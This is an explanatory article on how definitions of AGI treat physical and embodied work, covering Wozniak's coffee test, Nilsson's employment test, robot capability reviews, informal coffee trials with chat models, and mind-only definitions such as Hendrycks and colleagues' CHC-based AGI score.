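# Physical and embodied task requirements in definitions of AGI

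## Four ways a definition of AGI can treat physical work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of ability of a human being, unlike a program that can only play chess or translate documents. Companies name AGI as their goal and forecasters publish dates for its arrival, but they disagree about what a system must do to qualify, including whether it must do physical work. Some definitions accept software alone, while others require a machine that can handle objects, for example to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen or do a plumber's job. Robots have improved more slowly than software, so the choice of definition could change the expected date substantially, though perhaps less than one would think.

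Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes a prediction that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky made in 1970, before the term AGI existed, of machines that would read Shakespeare, play office politics and grease a car. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, coined the term in 1997, as Kahn recounts in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026). He meant systems that people could use in nearly any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. It is unclear from his wording whether the machine must do physical work itself or only direct a person who does it. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, independently proposed the same term to his collaborator Ben Goertzel, and it caught on.

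*As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, in Science News, reports that AGI at first meant a computer able to do anything a person can, including fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed the definition to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable tasks among those. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave Scientific American much the same history. The pattern behind it is called Moravec's paradox. Tasks that people find easy, such as twisting a doorknob, tend to be hard for machines, and the reverse.

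Physical and non-physical definitions of AGI have coexisted for most of the term's life, sometimes in the work of one person. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a proposal for grading AI systems by levels of AGI, credit Legg and Goertzel with popularising a definition that covers only cognitive tasks. Goertzel also helped to put forward the coffee-making test in 2012, which requires physical work.

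### Why no test settles the matter

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. People disagree about what counts as AGI as well as about whether today's systems are good enough. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions.

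The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that AGI's generality probably means there will never be a single test for it. Morris and colleagues observe that even passing every task on a list may not show that a system is an AGI, though failing some of the tasks may show that it isn't.

Machines also often pass tests in unexpected ways. *What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that leading AI scientists of the 1950s considered chess the core of human intellect. Machines later beat the best players but remained useless at everything else. Physical tests have the same problem. The author says he might have taken a driverless car as a sign of AGI in the 1960s, but Google built its car with what he calls "cheats", such as mapping nearly every road in advance.

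*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that "intelligence" is partly a term of praise, so whoever defines it decides which behaviour is worth having. If this is right, we cannot determine by measurement alone whether manual skill belongs in AGI, because the answer also depends on what people value.

### Excluded, named, implied or left open

The simplest treatment is to leave physical work out. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores systems on ten mental abilities and omits motor skill and touch, because the aim is to measure the mind rather than its actuators (the parts of a robot that move things) or sensors.

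A definition can instead name a physical task. The best-known example is the coffee test, in which a robot has to go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an employment test that includes physical work without naming any. To pass, machines must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, which include roofing and nursing as well as accountancy.

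OpenAI's Charter leaves open whether manual work counts. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues note that this phrase might imply robotics, but they doubt that OpenAI meant it that way, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, because a company can drop a line of research when progress is slow or money is short without changing its mind about what its goal includes.

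A program that matches a well-educated adult at every mental task but has no robot to control would meet the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues and fail the coffee test and the employment test. Whether it would satisfy the Charter depends on how one reads "most". A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen but do nothing else would pass the coffee test and fail every other definition. So a definition with a physical requirement is not necessarily stricter than one without, because strictness also depends on the definition's other requirements. MIRI ranks the coffee test as probably easier than the employment test.

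Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks without explaining why, even though such tasks are no harder to turn into tests than mental ones. The complaint is mostly fair. Morris and colleagues do remark that physical abilities seem to lag behind the others, but while this is a reason to expect those abilities later, it gives little reason to think that general intelligence doesn't require them.

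### Embodiment as a requirement and as a route

Embodiment, the usual term in these arguments, means having a body with sensors to perceive its surroundings and actuators to change them. Some researchers also use the term for a simulated body in a virtual world, but the coffee test requires a real one. People who say that AGI "needs embodiment" can mean either of two things, and the difference matters for forecasts.

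People who say AGI requires a body may be defining the term so that a system without one doesn't count, however clever it is. Or they may be predicting that nobody will manage to build a clever enough system without giving it a body to learn with, and that prediction could turn out to be false.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) takes the predictive approach. It hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence, mainly because the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent are humans and other animals, which all have bodies. This inference is weak, because every agreed example of intelligence is also made of living cells, and few people conclude that cells are necessary. By contrast, *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues that embodiment matters for understanding human intelligence, but that the general concept of intelligence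 should allow for agents with different bodies or none.

If the hypothesis in *NeuroAI and Beyond* holds, AI will need progress in embodiment to meet even a definition that tests only mental abilities, so dropping the physical requirement brings the date of AGI forward by less than it otherwise would. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their definition but grant that embodiment may be critical to some paths toward AGI.

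One way to resolve the disagreement over physical work is to use a second term. *Physical AI* (2026) uses "Physical AGI" for a system that combines broad understanding with reliable action and can solve unfamiliar real-world problems about as well as capable humans. AGI and Physical AGI could then arrive at different times.

### Knowledge, hardware and deployment

The word "physical" is imprecise because it covers three things that may arrive years apart: knowing what to do, having hardware that can do it, and having enough robots at work for it to matter.

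A current chatbot can explain how to load a dishwasher: scrape the plates and face them toward the spray, put the glasses on the upper rack, and point the sharp knives down. Doing the job also takes an arm that can reach the back of the lower rack and a hand that can hold a wet wine glass without dropping or crushing it. A robot that can do all this in one laboratory kitchen still won't load other people's dishwashers until a manufacturer builds it in large numbers, sells it at a price households will pay, and keeps the machines running.

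Anthropic tested how far general chat models get when they drive robots directly. With no robotics training, such a model can, on a good run, pick a plate off a counter and set it on a stove. Rivière and Denain warn in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) that a task which looks solved in a demonstration may prove brittle in deployment. The models Anthropic tested could not control humanoid robots without a pretrained policy, which is separate control software already trained to move the body. TechCentral.ie's *Robots can pour cocktails and run marathons* (2026) reports from an industry meeting in Boston that humanoid robots can do single jobs such as folding laundry but are a long way from doing many different jobs on command.

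Knowledge and hardware are harder to separate than the dishwasher example suggests, because knowing how to move is also a kind of knowledge. At Davos, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that today's systems can pass the bar exam and write code but "don't really deal with the real world", and that this is why there are no domestic robots (Fortune, 2026). LeCun has a stake in the argument, having left Meta to found his own AI company. If he is right, the lack of domestic robots is evidence of a gap in intelligence rather than hardware, and a definition that excludes motor skill as a hardware matter overlooks part of that gap.

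Teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance, is a rough way to check whether hardware or software is holding a robot back. If a human operator can load a dishwasher with the robot's arms but the robot's software cannot, the arms are good enough for the task and the software needs to improve.

Most definitions require capability but not deployment. Morris and colleagues make this a principle, since laws or public unease could prevent a capable system from being deployed. Nilsson came to a similar view. MIRI quotes him as saying that the employment test can be about whether we are able to automate jobs, rather than whether anyone has done so. One working robot could therefore pass the coffee test, and a few well-equipped prototypes could in principle pass Nilsson's. One exception is a 2023 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI which, according to reporting that Kahn cites,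 defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A single prototype would be poor evidence that a technology could earn that much.

A forecast for "AGI including physical work" may therefore be about control software, mechanical hands or factory output, and forecasters do not always say which.

### What a forecast date is

Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years. The usual summary is the median date, the date by which a forecaster or group gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. Someone who gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2036 and 75% by 2050 has a median date of 2036. That person is not predicting that AGI will arrive in 2036, because they also give a 50% chance that it arrives later or never.

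Public figures often give only a date instead. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide) reports that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten years away, so his estimate moved one to seven years earlier in about ten months. Forecasts made at different times can easily differ by that much for reasons unrelated to robots.

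If a definition of AGI requires several abilities, a system meets it only once it has all of them. A physical requirement therefore delays the date only if manual skill is the last to be achieved. Long-term memory, for example, may take longer. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, a score of zero for storing new memories.

Subtracting one median date from another also does not necessarily give the median or average delay between two events. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI will master mental work in 2030, 2035 or 2040, with equal probability. Whichever year it is, she thinks there is a 60% chance that capable robots will arrive at the same time and a 40% chance that they will take another twenty years. Her median date is 2035 for mental work and 2040 for mental and physical work together, a gap of five years, but her median delay is zero and her average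 delay is eight years.

Some people expect the delay to be short. The blog Second Thoughts claimed that once AI can handle most knowledge work, highly capable robots will follow "within a few years at most". When a reader asked how plausible this was, given that physical-labour-intensive industries make up more than a quarter of US GDP, the author replied that he was going on intuition, drawn partly from recent progress in robot hardware and software. Forecasts, surveys and robot trials offer more than intuition for judging whether a physical requirement delays the forecast date of AGI, and by how much.

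## The coffee test and other robot tests, and what robots have done so far

The coffee test comes from a prediction that, according to MIRI, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak made to PC World in July 2007. He said that no robot would ever manage to make coffee in a stranger's home. He later sounded more hopeful. Assembly Magazine reports that he challenged inventors to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup in his own house, and that he thought this would be a good goal for a 15-year-old.

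In 2009, J. Storrs Hall, who works on AI and nanotechnology, turned the remark into a written test for a University of Tennessee workshop where researchers were trying to agree on milestones toward AGI. His protocol appears in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which Hall co-wrote, reprinted it almost unchanged.

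One of the few changes affects what passing the test would show. Hall had offered the task as a *pons asinorum* for AGI with a body. This is an old name for an early theorem in Euclid that weak students could not get past, so it suggests an early hurdle. The 2012 paper instead compares the task to the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, and that sounds much more like a final test. If Hall's description is right, a robot must be able to pass the test to have general intelligence, but passing may not be enough.

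### The protocol

The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary house or apartment. It has to ring or knock, explain itself to whoever answers, and wait for an invitation before going in. Then it finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, makes the coffee the way the householder likes it, and serves it in a different room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team that built the robot and no special knowledge of AI. Nobody may physically help the robot, but it may ask questions, and in practice it must, to find out whether the householder takes milk, for example.

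Adams and colleagues split part of the coffee test into smaller tasks, several of which have little to do with coffee. At the door, the robot must notice if it has come to the wrong house, if no one is home, or if it isn't welcome. On the way to the kitchen, it must follow gestures without bumping into furniture or pets. In the kitchen, it must cope with missing parts. It might need to know, for instance, that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator doesn't. It could work this out by understanding how liquids and containers behave, or from experience with enough pots.

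Hall thought the main difficulty was combining all these skills. Engineers usually define a robot's problem in advance by telling it what the object is and where it should go. In a stranger's kitchen, the robot has to work out what the problems are itself.

The protocol has no time limit or pass mark. Hall guessed that a 10-year-old who had practised for a week in various homes could make coffee in the vast majority of houses, but he didn't say how many houses a robot should succeed in. Gunz (2026), in *The robot coffee test*, a post on an investment blog, quotes a stricter version that requires success in three unfamiliar homes without any mistakes. Goertzel and colleagues' 2012 wording is looser than Hall's, since it doesn't require the robot to hold a conversation at the door, make the coffee to the householder's taste or serve it.

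Hall, writing for the Foresight Institute, also described the coffee test as a special case of Nilsson's employment test, because Nilsson's list of sample jobs includes housekeeping.

### Why put a body in the test?

Goertzel also proposed the robot college student test, which MIRI ranks as probably harder. A robot passes if it enrols at a human university, takes classes as human students do, and earns a degree. The physical demands depend on the degree. A chemistry student has to handle glassware and a nursing student has to handle patients, but a mathematics student needs little physical ability beyond getting to the lecture hall, and doesn't need even that if the course is online.

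Most of the seven scenarios in Adams and colleagues need no robot. In one, a program learns to play video games that its developers have never seen, and in another, it works through a grade school's reading curriculum. A preschool scenario comes in two forms, one with a robot among real blocks and balls and the other in a virtual world. The high-school scenario is almost the opposite of Goertzel's test, because the student is an avatar on a classroom screen and receives the lesson as ready-made symbols instead of video. If software can't convert the classroom into symbols, hidden staff may do it. The avatar still has to make academic progress and get along with its classmates.

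Adams and colleagues nevertheless had reasons for wanting a body in some of the tests. Human intelligence develops in a body with many thousands of sensors, in surroundings that respond to what the body does. They saw matching the richness of that experience as one of the distinctive challenges of AGI, and so thought a physical preschool would add significant value over a virtual one. They also worried that researchers who choose a testing environment first will tend to pick only the tasks that suit it. Someone who tests a system through a text window will naturally set it text problems, and may then conclude that intelligence consists only of solving them. To guard against this, Adams and colleagues listed a broad range of human abilities, including touch, tool use and building things out of objects, before choosing tasks.

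But they did not think research should wait for robots. Until better systems exist, they would let a rough substitute, or even a person, handle vision and fine motor control. They also complained that nearly every project that used a body had built its own, which was incompatible with the others, so other researchers usually couldn't repeat the work. Robot tests are still hard to repeat, because giving two robots the same kitchen in the same state is much harder than giving two chatbots the same exam.

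### Training for a single chore

Hall anticipated the obvious objection to the coffee test, that a company could build a robot that only makes coffee. He granted that programmers could hand-code most of the skills, but argued that anyone who only wanted coffee would find it much cheaper to build a coffeemaker into the robot. So the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that learns, and that robot could learn similar chores too. Adams and colleagues concluded that the test would be extremely difficult to cheat.

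Hall's argument is partly out of date because he compared general learning with hand-coding, and robot makers now have something in between. The roboticist Benjie Holson, who devised a "Robot Olympics" of household tasks, describes the method in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings. Holson had expected some of his tasks, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter, to need a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did them with cameras alone, and he admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible. Rivière and Denain report that the company collected under nine hours of task-specific data for most of the tasks. A company that wanted the publicity of passing the coffee test could do the same for coffee in a few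 hundred kitchens, even though this would be an expensive way to make a cup of coffee.

To make coffee in almost any home, such a robot would have to recognise unfamiliar objects and open unfamiliar cupboards, skills that are useful for other chores. But its success would be weak evidence that it could load a dishwasher, and weaker evidence that it could learn a trade.

A system could pass a test with more chores and still be what Adams and colleagues call a "big switch statement", a bundle of separate narrow programs plus a selector that picks the right one for each task. They suggest testing a few dozen related and fairly broad tasks, in a setting the developers don't know in advance. By this standard, the coffee test has the right kind of setting but too narrow a task.

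### What robots could do by February 2026

In a February 2026 review, Rivière and Denain graded robots on concrete tasks. Their lowest grade, "early research stage", means robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means robots have some of the skills but are nowhere near practical use. "Validated in lab" means robots have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable under controlled conditions. The two highest grades are for pilot and full commercial deployment. They also looked at transfer, a robot's ability to do a task with objects or in places not included in its training.

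| Task | Grade | Reliability and limits | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | Fragments only | No full attempt to time | No evidence |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Single skills, such as cooking meat | A sandwich takes 2.5 times as long as a person needs | No evidence |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | No attempt at the full task | 27 seconds per plug in one study of exposed ports | No evidence |
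| Insert keys and other small objects | Significant limits in lab | Often low or unclear | 3–5 times slower than a person | No evidence |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Parts of the job, never the whole | From 40% slower to over 4 times slower | Some, for wiping and storing |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | About 5 times slower on towels, 10 times or more on jeans | 50 new items in a new home |
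| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow; companies often speed up the videos | New homes and items |
| Pick items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% | Close to human | Many items, in a setting built around the robot |

Of these tasks, the furniture task is most like assembling a kit from its instructions, which one well-known forecasting question on AGI requires. Rivière and Denain specified a piece of furniture that the robot had not trained on and allowed four times as long as an average person would take. In the best attempt they found, a robot at Berkeley held planks in position while a person drove all the screws. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

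Robots were better at plugging in cables than the grade suggests, at least where they could see and reach the socket. In one study, a robot inserted four types of connector without failing. The battery maker CATL claims that humanoid robots connect its battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. Working inside a PC case is harder because the space is cramped and the robot can barely see what it is doing.

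Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average across the Robot Olympics tasks. They beat Holson's challenge by completing tasks on camera, but they didn't do so dependably. Long tasks are harder still, because a robot that completes each step 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will get through ten steps only about 60% of the time. Some robots have managed much longer sequences. OODA Loop's *US’s Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* relays the company's claim that its robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 actions over four minutes, but we can't infer its success rate from one successful run.

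Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day or do the laundry while its owner is out. Speed matters more for coffee, because someone is waiting for it, and a seven-minute job takes 35 minutes at a fifth of human speed.

They do think the main obstacle is transfer, which the coffee test also measures. Robots had already made coffee. Electronics360's *AI robot tackles coffee-making while also tackling real-world challenges* (2025) describes one at Edinburgh University that could adapt to obstacles as it worked. Jacobs, in *The age of household robots might finally be here*, describes a wheeled robot called Memo that filled and tamped the filter of an espresso machine, locked it in place and served the coffee. Those movements are harder than spooning instant coffee into a mug, but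 neither demonstration met the conditions of the coffee test, which requires a robot to work in a stranger's house with a machine it has never used.

Rivière and Denain's findings suggest which parts of making coffee a robot would struggle with, though they did not grade that task. Moving around buildings was the most mature skill they assessed, and some robots could tidy homes that were new to them. But robots had done little with kitchen appliances other than dishwashers, and adapting to unfamiliar controls was still an open problem.

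Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites Stanford's AI Index as reporting that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 95% success rate on T-shirts, because companies report results for the chores they have trained their robots on, and a broad set of chores will include many that nobody has worked on.

### What has changed since

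The biggest change since February 2026 is in how well general-purpose AI models can control robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a technical report from October, tested OpenAI's model on 12 sets of simulated robot tasks. Where recordings of successful attempts were available, Astra analyzed them before the test and wrote notes, sample movements and code for its own use. It then attempted the task, with up to ten times the usual number of steps. Astra scored 81.9% on RoboDojo, which tests precise work with robot arms, and 87.3% on DexJoCo, which tests robot hands.

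On four tasks from another benchmark, the notes raised Astra's success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. On RoboDojo, the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, because Astra often detected a failed action and tried something else.

Neither kind of help is easy to provide in a stranger's kitchen. Recordings of successful attempts are expensive to make with real robots, and the notes helped less the more a task differed from the recorded ones. Extra attempts are less useful outside a simulation, since a real robot that drops a cup may not get a second try. When the same researchers tried Astra on eight real robot setups, it did well at picking objects up from a table but had difficulty with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. In a more realistic household simulation they built, without recordings, Astra had trouble working out unfamiliar mechanisms and could lose track of the side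 effects of its actions, such as a refrigerator door it had left open.

Tests by RoboCurve, a non-profit, also had uneven results, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*. Controlling two robot arms, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in eight. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in only two of 20 attempts.

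A general model can instead supervise a specialised one that can already control the robot. Anthropic found that this usually does worse than leaving the specialised model alone, although the best supervisors reduce performance only slightly and the strongest models help with tasks that the specialised model can't do by itself. The Astra researchers found that the combination substantially outperformed Astra alone but required a lot of computation. These results suggest that the specialised model still contributes much of the skill on familiar tasks and that the general model becomes useful in unfamiliar situations, both of which would be common in a coffee test.

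Robots have also made some progress in unfamiliar homes. Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reports that Apple trained a system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes, and that a robot using it then achieved a 91% success rate in real interiors it had not seen before. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoid robots for a home-cleaning service. Yet in December, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still counted folding a single towel among the trickiest tasks for robots. By February, a robot from DYNA Robotics had folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients, so a robot's ability to fold towels evidently depends a good deal on the towels and the setting.

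Benchmarks have started to include easier coffee tasks. In one task from *RobotAgentBench* (2026), the machine and cup are already in place, and the robot only has to press a button to start the coffee and again to stop it, while the lighting changes. The benchmark's open-ended scenarios are closer to what Hall had in mind. The robot gets a broad request, such as preparing dinner or hosting guests, and has to work out the separate jobs itself. But it is given notes on the household's preferences and where things are kept, which Hall's robot would have to ask about or discover.

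In July 2026, Gunz treated the coffee test as not yet passed, and cited a median expert prediction of 2034 without saying who the experts were.

### The coffee test with human hands

In December 2025 an experimenter in London ran an informal version of the coffee test without a robot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model from Anthropic, gave written instructions, and the experimenter carried them out and sent back photographs. Any failure would therefore have little to do with motors or grippers.

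Claude eventually got a cup of coffee made, but it needed a lot of help. It mistook a blue Thermos mug for a black French press, and cocoa powder for the instant coffee beside it, although it then sensibly asked for a closer photograph. The kitchen's kettle was on a counter that Claude never asked to see, so it had water heated in a saucepan instead. It then got the saucepan's position wrong and had the experimenter light a different burner. Claude never noticed the mistake, and the experimenter gave up and moved the pan.

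A reader of the transcript counted three errors that Claude could not have recovered from without human help, and used them to estimate roughly how long a task Claude could complete. An experienced person might need seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, so three errors is one every 2.3 minutes of human working time. If errors occur at random at that rate, the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes without such an error is e^(−*t*/2.3). Claude would therefore have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 1.6 minutes. Because the estimate rests on only three errors, the 95% confidence interval for that task length runs from 33 seconds to 8 minutes.

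Claude misidentified objects, lost track of where things were, and tended to rely on what it had already seen rather than look around. Better hands would not have fixed any of these problems. A person who walks into a kitchen glances along all the counters without thinking about it, but Claude had to ask for each view and often didn't. Newer models may be better at this. In the October tests, Astra moved the robot's camera to get the views it needed.

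The trial probably makes Claude look somewhat worse than it was. Guiding someone by text and occasional photographs is hard for people too, and nobody ran the same test with a human giving the instructions. Early on, the experimenter may also have misunderstood which door Claude meant. But the experimenter quietly helped several times, and knew without being told how firmly to hold the mug and when to stop pouring.

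Other people repeated the exercise in their own homes with mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes in a smaller and tidier apartment. GPT-5.5 finished in six minutes with one slip, forgetting to have the kettle opened before turning on the tap, though the kitchen was next to the entrance. Two later Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, failed badly. Claude kept telling the tester to press a button on an espresso machine that wasn't the power button, and at one point suggested reporting the machine as broken. These are single attempts in different kitchens, so they can't be used to rank the models. They suggest that by 2026 some chat models could handle the planning and object recognition in the coffee test in an easy home, as long as a person did the physical movement.

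### How to judge a claimed pass

A company will eventually announce that its robot has passed the coffee test, most likely with a video. Hall's protocol covers some of the questions to ask about such a claim, but he wrote it before companies could train robots cheaply for a single chore.

- Was the home unfamiliar? The developers should not have chosen, arranged or mapped it.
- Did anyone steer the robot? In University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense says that most of the humanoids people see are either under remote control or limited to very specific chores. The company 1X launched its Neo as a consumer-ready home robot while a person off to the side was controlling it.
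- Did the robot train specifically on making coffee? Some practice is fair, since Hall allowed his imaginary 10-year-old a week of it. But if the developers recorded hundreds of coffee-making demonstrations, the result is mainly evidence about coffee. A good check is to ask the robot for a different chore in the same kitchen.
- How often did it succeed? One success is compatible with a very low success rate. Even ten successes in ten homes would leave a robot with a true success rate of 75% a better than 5% chance of having simply been lucky.
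- Did the developers report the failures? They should say how many attempts they made and count the abandoned ones. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that volunteered to evaluate robots for a public ranking called RoboArena but often didn't complete the evaluations assigned to them. Missing results can distort a ranking even if every published result is accurate.

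HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech that Berliner Zeitung describes, is a good test case for these questions. It uses GPT-6 Astra to control a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall. In a kitchen it had never seen, the robot gathered bags of coffee on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice. In another task, it searched its stored images to find which drawer held someone's medicine, opened the drawer and handed the medicine over.

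The kitchen was new to the robot, but it was in a laboratory, not a stranger's home. The robot explored the room first and built a digital copy of it, which Hall's protocol neither allows nor forbids. Nobody appears to have steered the robot. Astra decided what to do and where, and a gaming laptop calculated the arm movements. HomeBody does particularly well on training because, according to the researchers, it needed no training data from the new kitchen, and Astra combined five general skills, such as grasping and opening drawers, instead of following a routine for each chore.

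The team has shown only two tasks in one kitchen, and neither was making coffee. The researchers are fairly open about what goes wrong, more so than in most robot videos. The robot stands still while Astra is processing, its finger motors overheat in longer use, and the video of the drawer task, which includes failed attempts, runs at up to 14 times normal speed. But the researchers don't give a count of failed attempts. HomeBody is therefore decent evidence that a general model can handle an unfamiliar kitchen without special training, but very little evidence about how often it would succeed.

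## Definitions that count only mental abilities

Under a definition of AGI that counts only mental abilities, Claude's result in the London coffee trial would depend on its instructions, and it would not matter that a person did the pouring. Claude would still have failed, because it confused objects and lost track of where things were. Such definitions do not require physical skill, but they do require much of what a robot needs to know to use its hands.

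### Ten abilities worth ten points each

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which they consider the best-tested model of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis to find scores that rise and fall together, since a shared ability may explain them. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow ones such as induction at the bottom. Most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

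The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues has ten components, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", and a score of 100% means AGI. Each component covers several narrower abilities with sample tasks. Because the definition describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time.

| Ability | A task of the kind tested | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
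|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve algebra and calculus problems | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
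| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, without inventing facts when asked about history | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

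GPT-5 lost 43 points, none of them for lacking a robot body. It lost ten for storing new memories and seven for speed, partly because it processed images and sound slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory storage and would then be like a person with amnesia. Developers can hide such a gap by giving the system long records of earlier conversations, but this gets expensive and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

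How a 2026 model would score is unclear. On 19 August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave figures only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) relied on the published scores. GPT-6 Astra would presumably do better than GPT-5 on unfamiliar problems, but that would be little evidence of whether it can remember a conversation from the previous week. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

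*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades several definitions of AGI, gives this one high marks for breadth. Psychologists had already settled the list of abilities, so nobody can quietly drop the ones a favoured system lacks. The definition covers many areas but doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions. Transfer is the main obstacle for robots, so a household robot would need it as well as motor skill, which the definition also omits.

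### How much of the body is really missing

Hendrycks and colleagues measure only mental abilities, but CHC theory, the psychological theory they use, doesn't require them to leave out the body. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* points out that the version they drew on has six further domains, covering sensory, motor and specialised abilities, and that they excluded all six. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) builds a measure of generality from the same theory but keeps a sensory and motor domain, citing evidence that the body is central to human thought. Researchers who accept the same theory of human intelligence can therefore disagree about whether an AGI must be able to move.

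The definition excludes physical abilities but still tests a good deal of physical understanding. Sample questions cover the path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase, whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window, and whether the events in a video are physically possible. GPT-5 scored zero on visual reasoning, the part that includes the zipper question. Claude's worst errors in the coffee trial were failures of physical understanding, so a system with a full score should make far fewer of them.

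Even movement gets in, through the mouse. "Pointer fluency" is worth one point, although moving a virtual mouse takes software and no muscles.

If Hendrycks and colleagues had added motor skill as an eleventh ability with the same weight as the rest, and GPT-5 had scored zero on it, its total would have fallen only from 57% to about 52%. The effect on the date of AGI could be much larger, because a system must get the full score to qualify, so it needs every ability on the list, whatever its weight.

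Hendrycks and colleagues treat "Replacement AI" as a separate milestone from AGI. They use the term for a system that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

### Google DeepMind's two frameworks

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, a grading scheme by Morris and colleagues, rates a system's performance and generality separately. It measures performance against people who have the relevant skill, so it compares a system's English writing only with that of adults fluent in English. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile. The levels above those are "Exceptional" and "Superhuman". The scheme classes a system as either narrow or general, and a general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

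A Competent AGI has to reach the median on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think this level best fits most earlier ideas of AGI, whereas the threshold in OpenAI's Charter fits Exceptional AGI better. The Competent level is easier to reach than a full score under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because it covers only most tasks, while a full score allows no gaps. The two definitions could therefore give quite different dates for the arrival of AGI, even though neither includes robotics.

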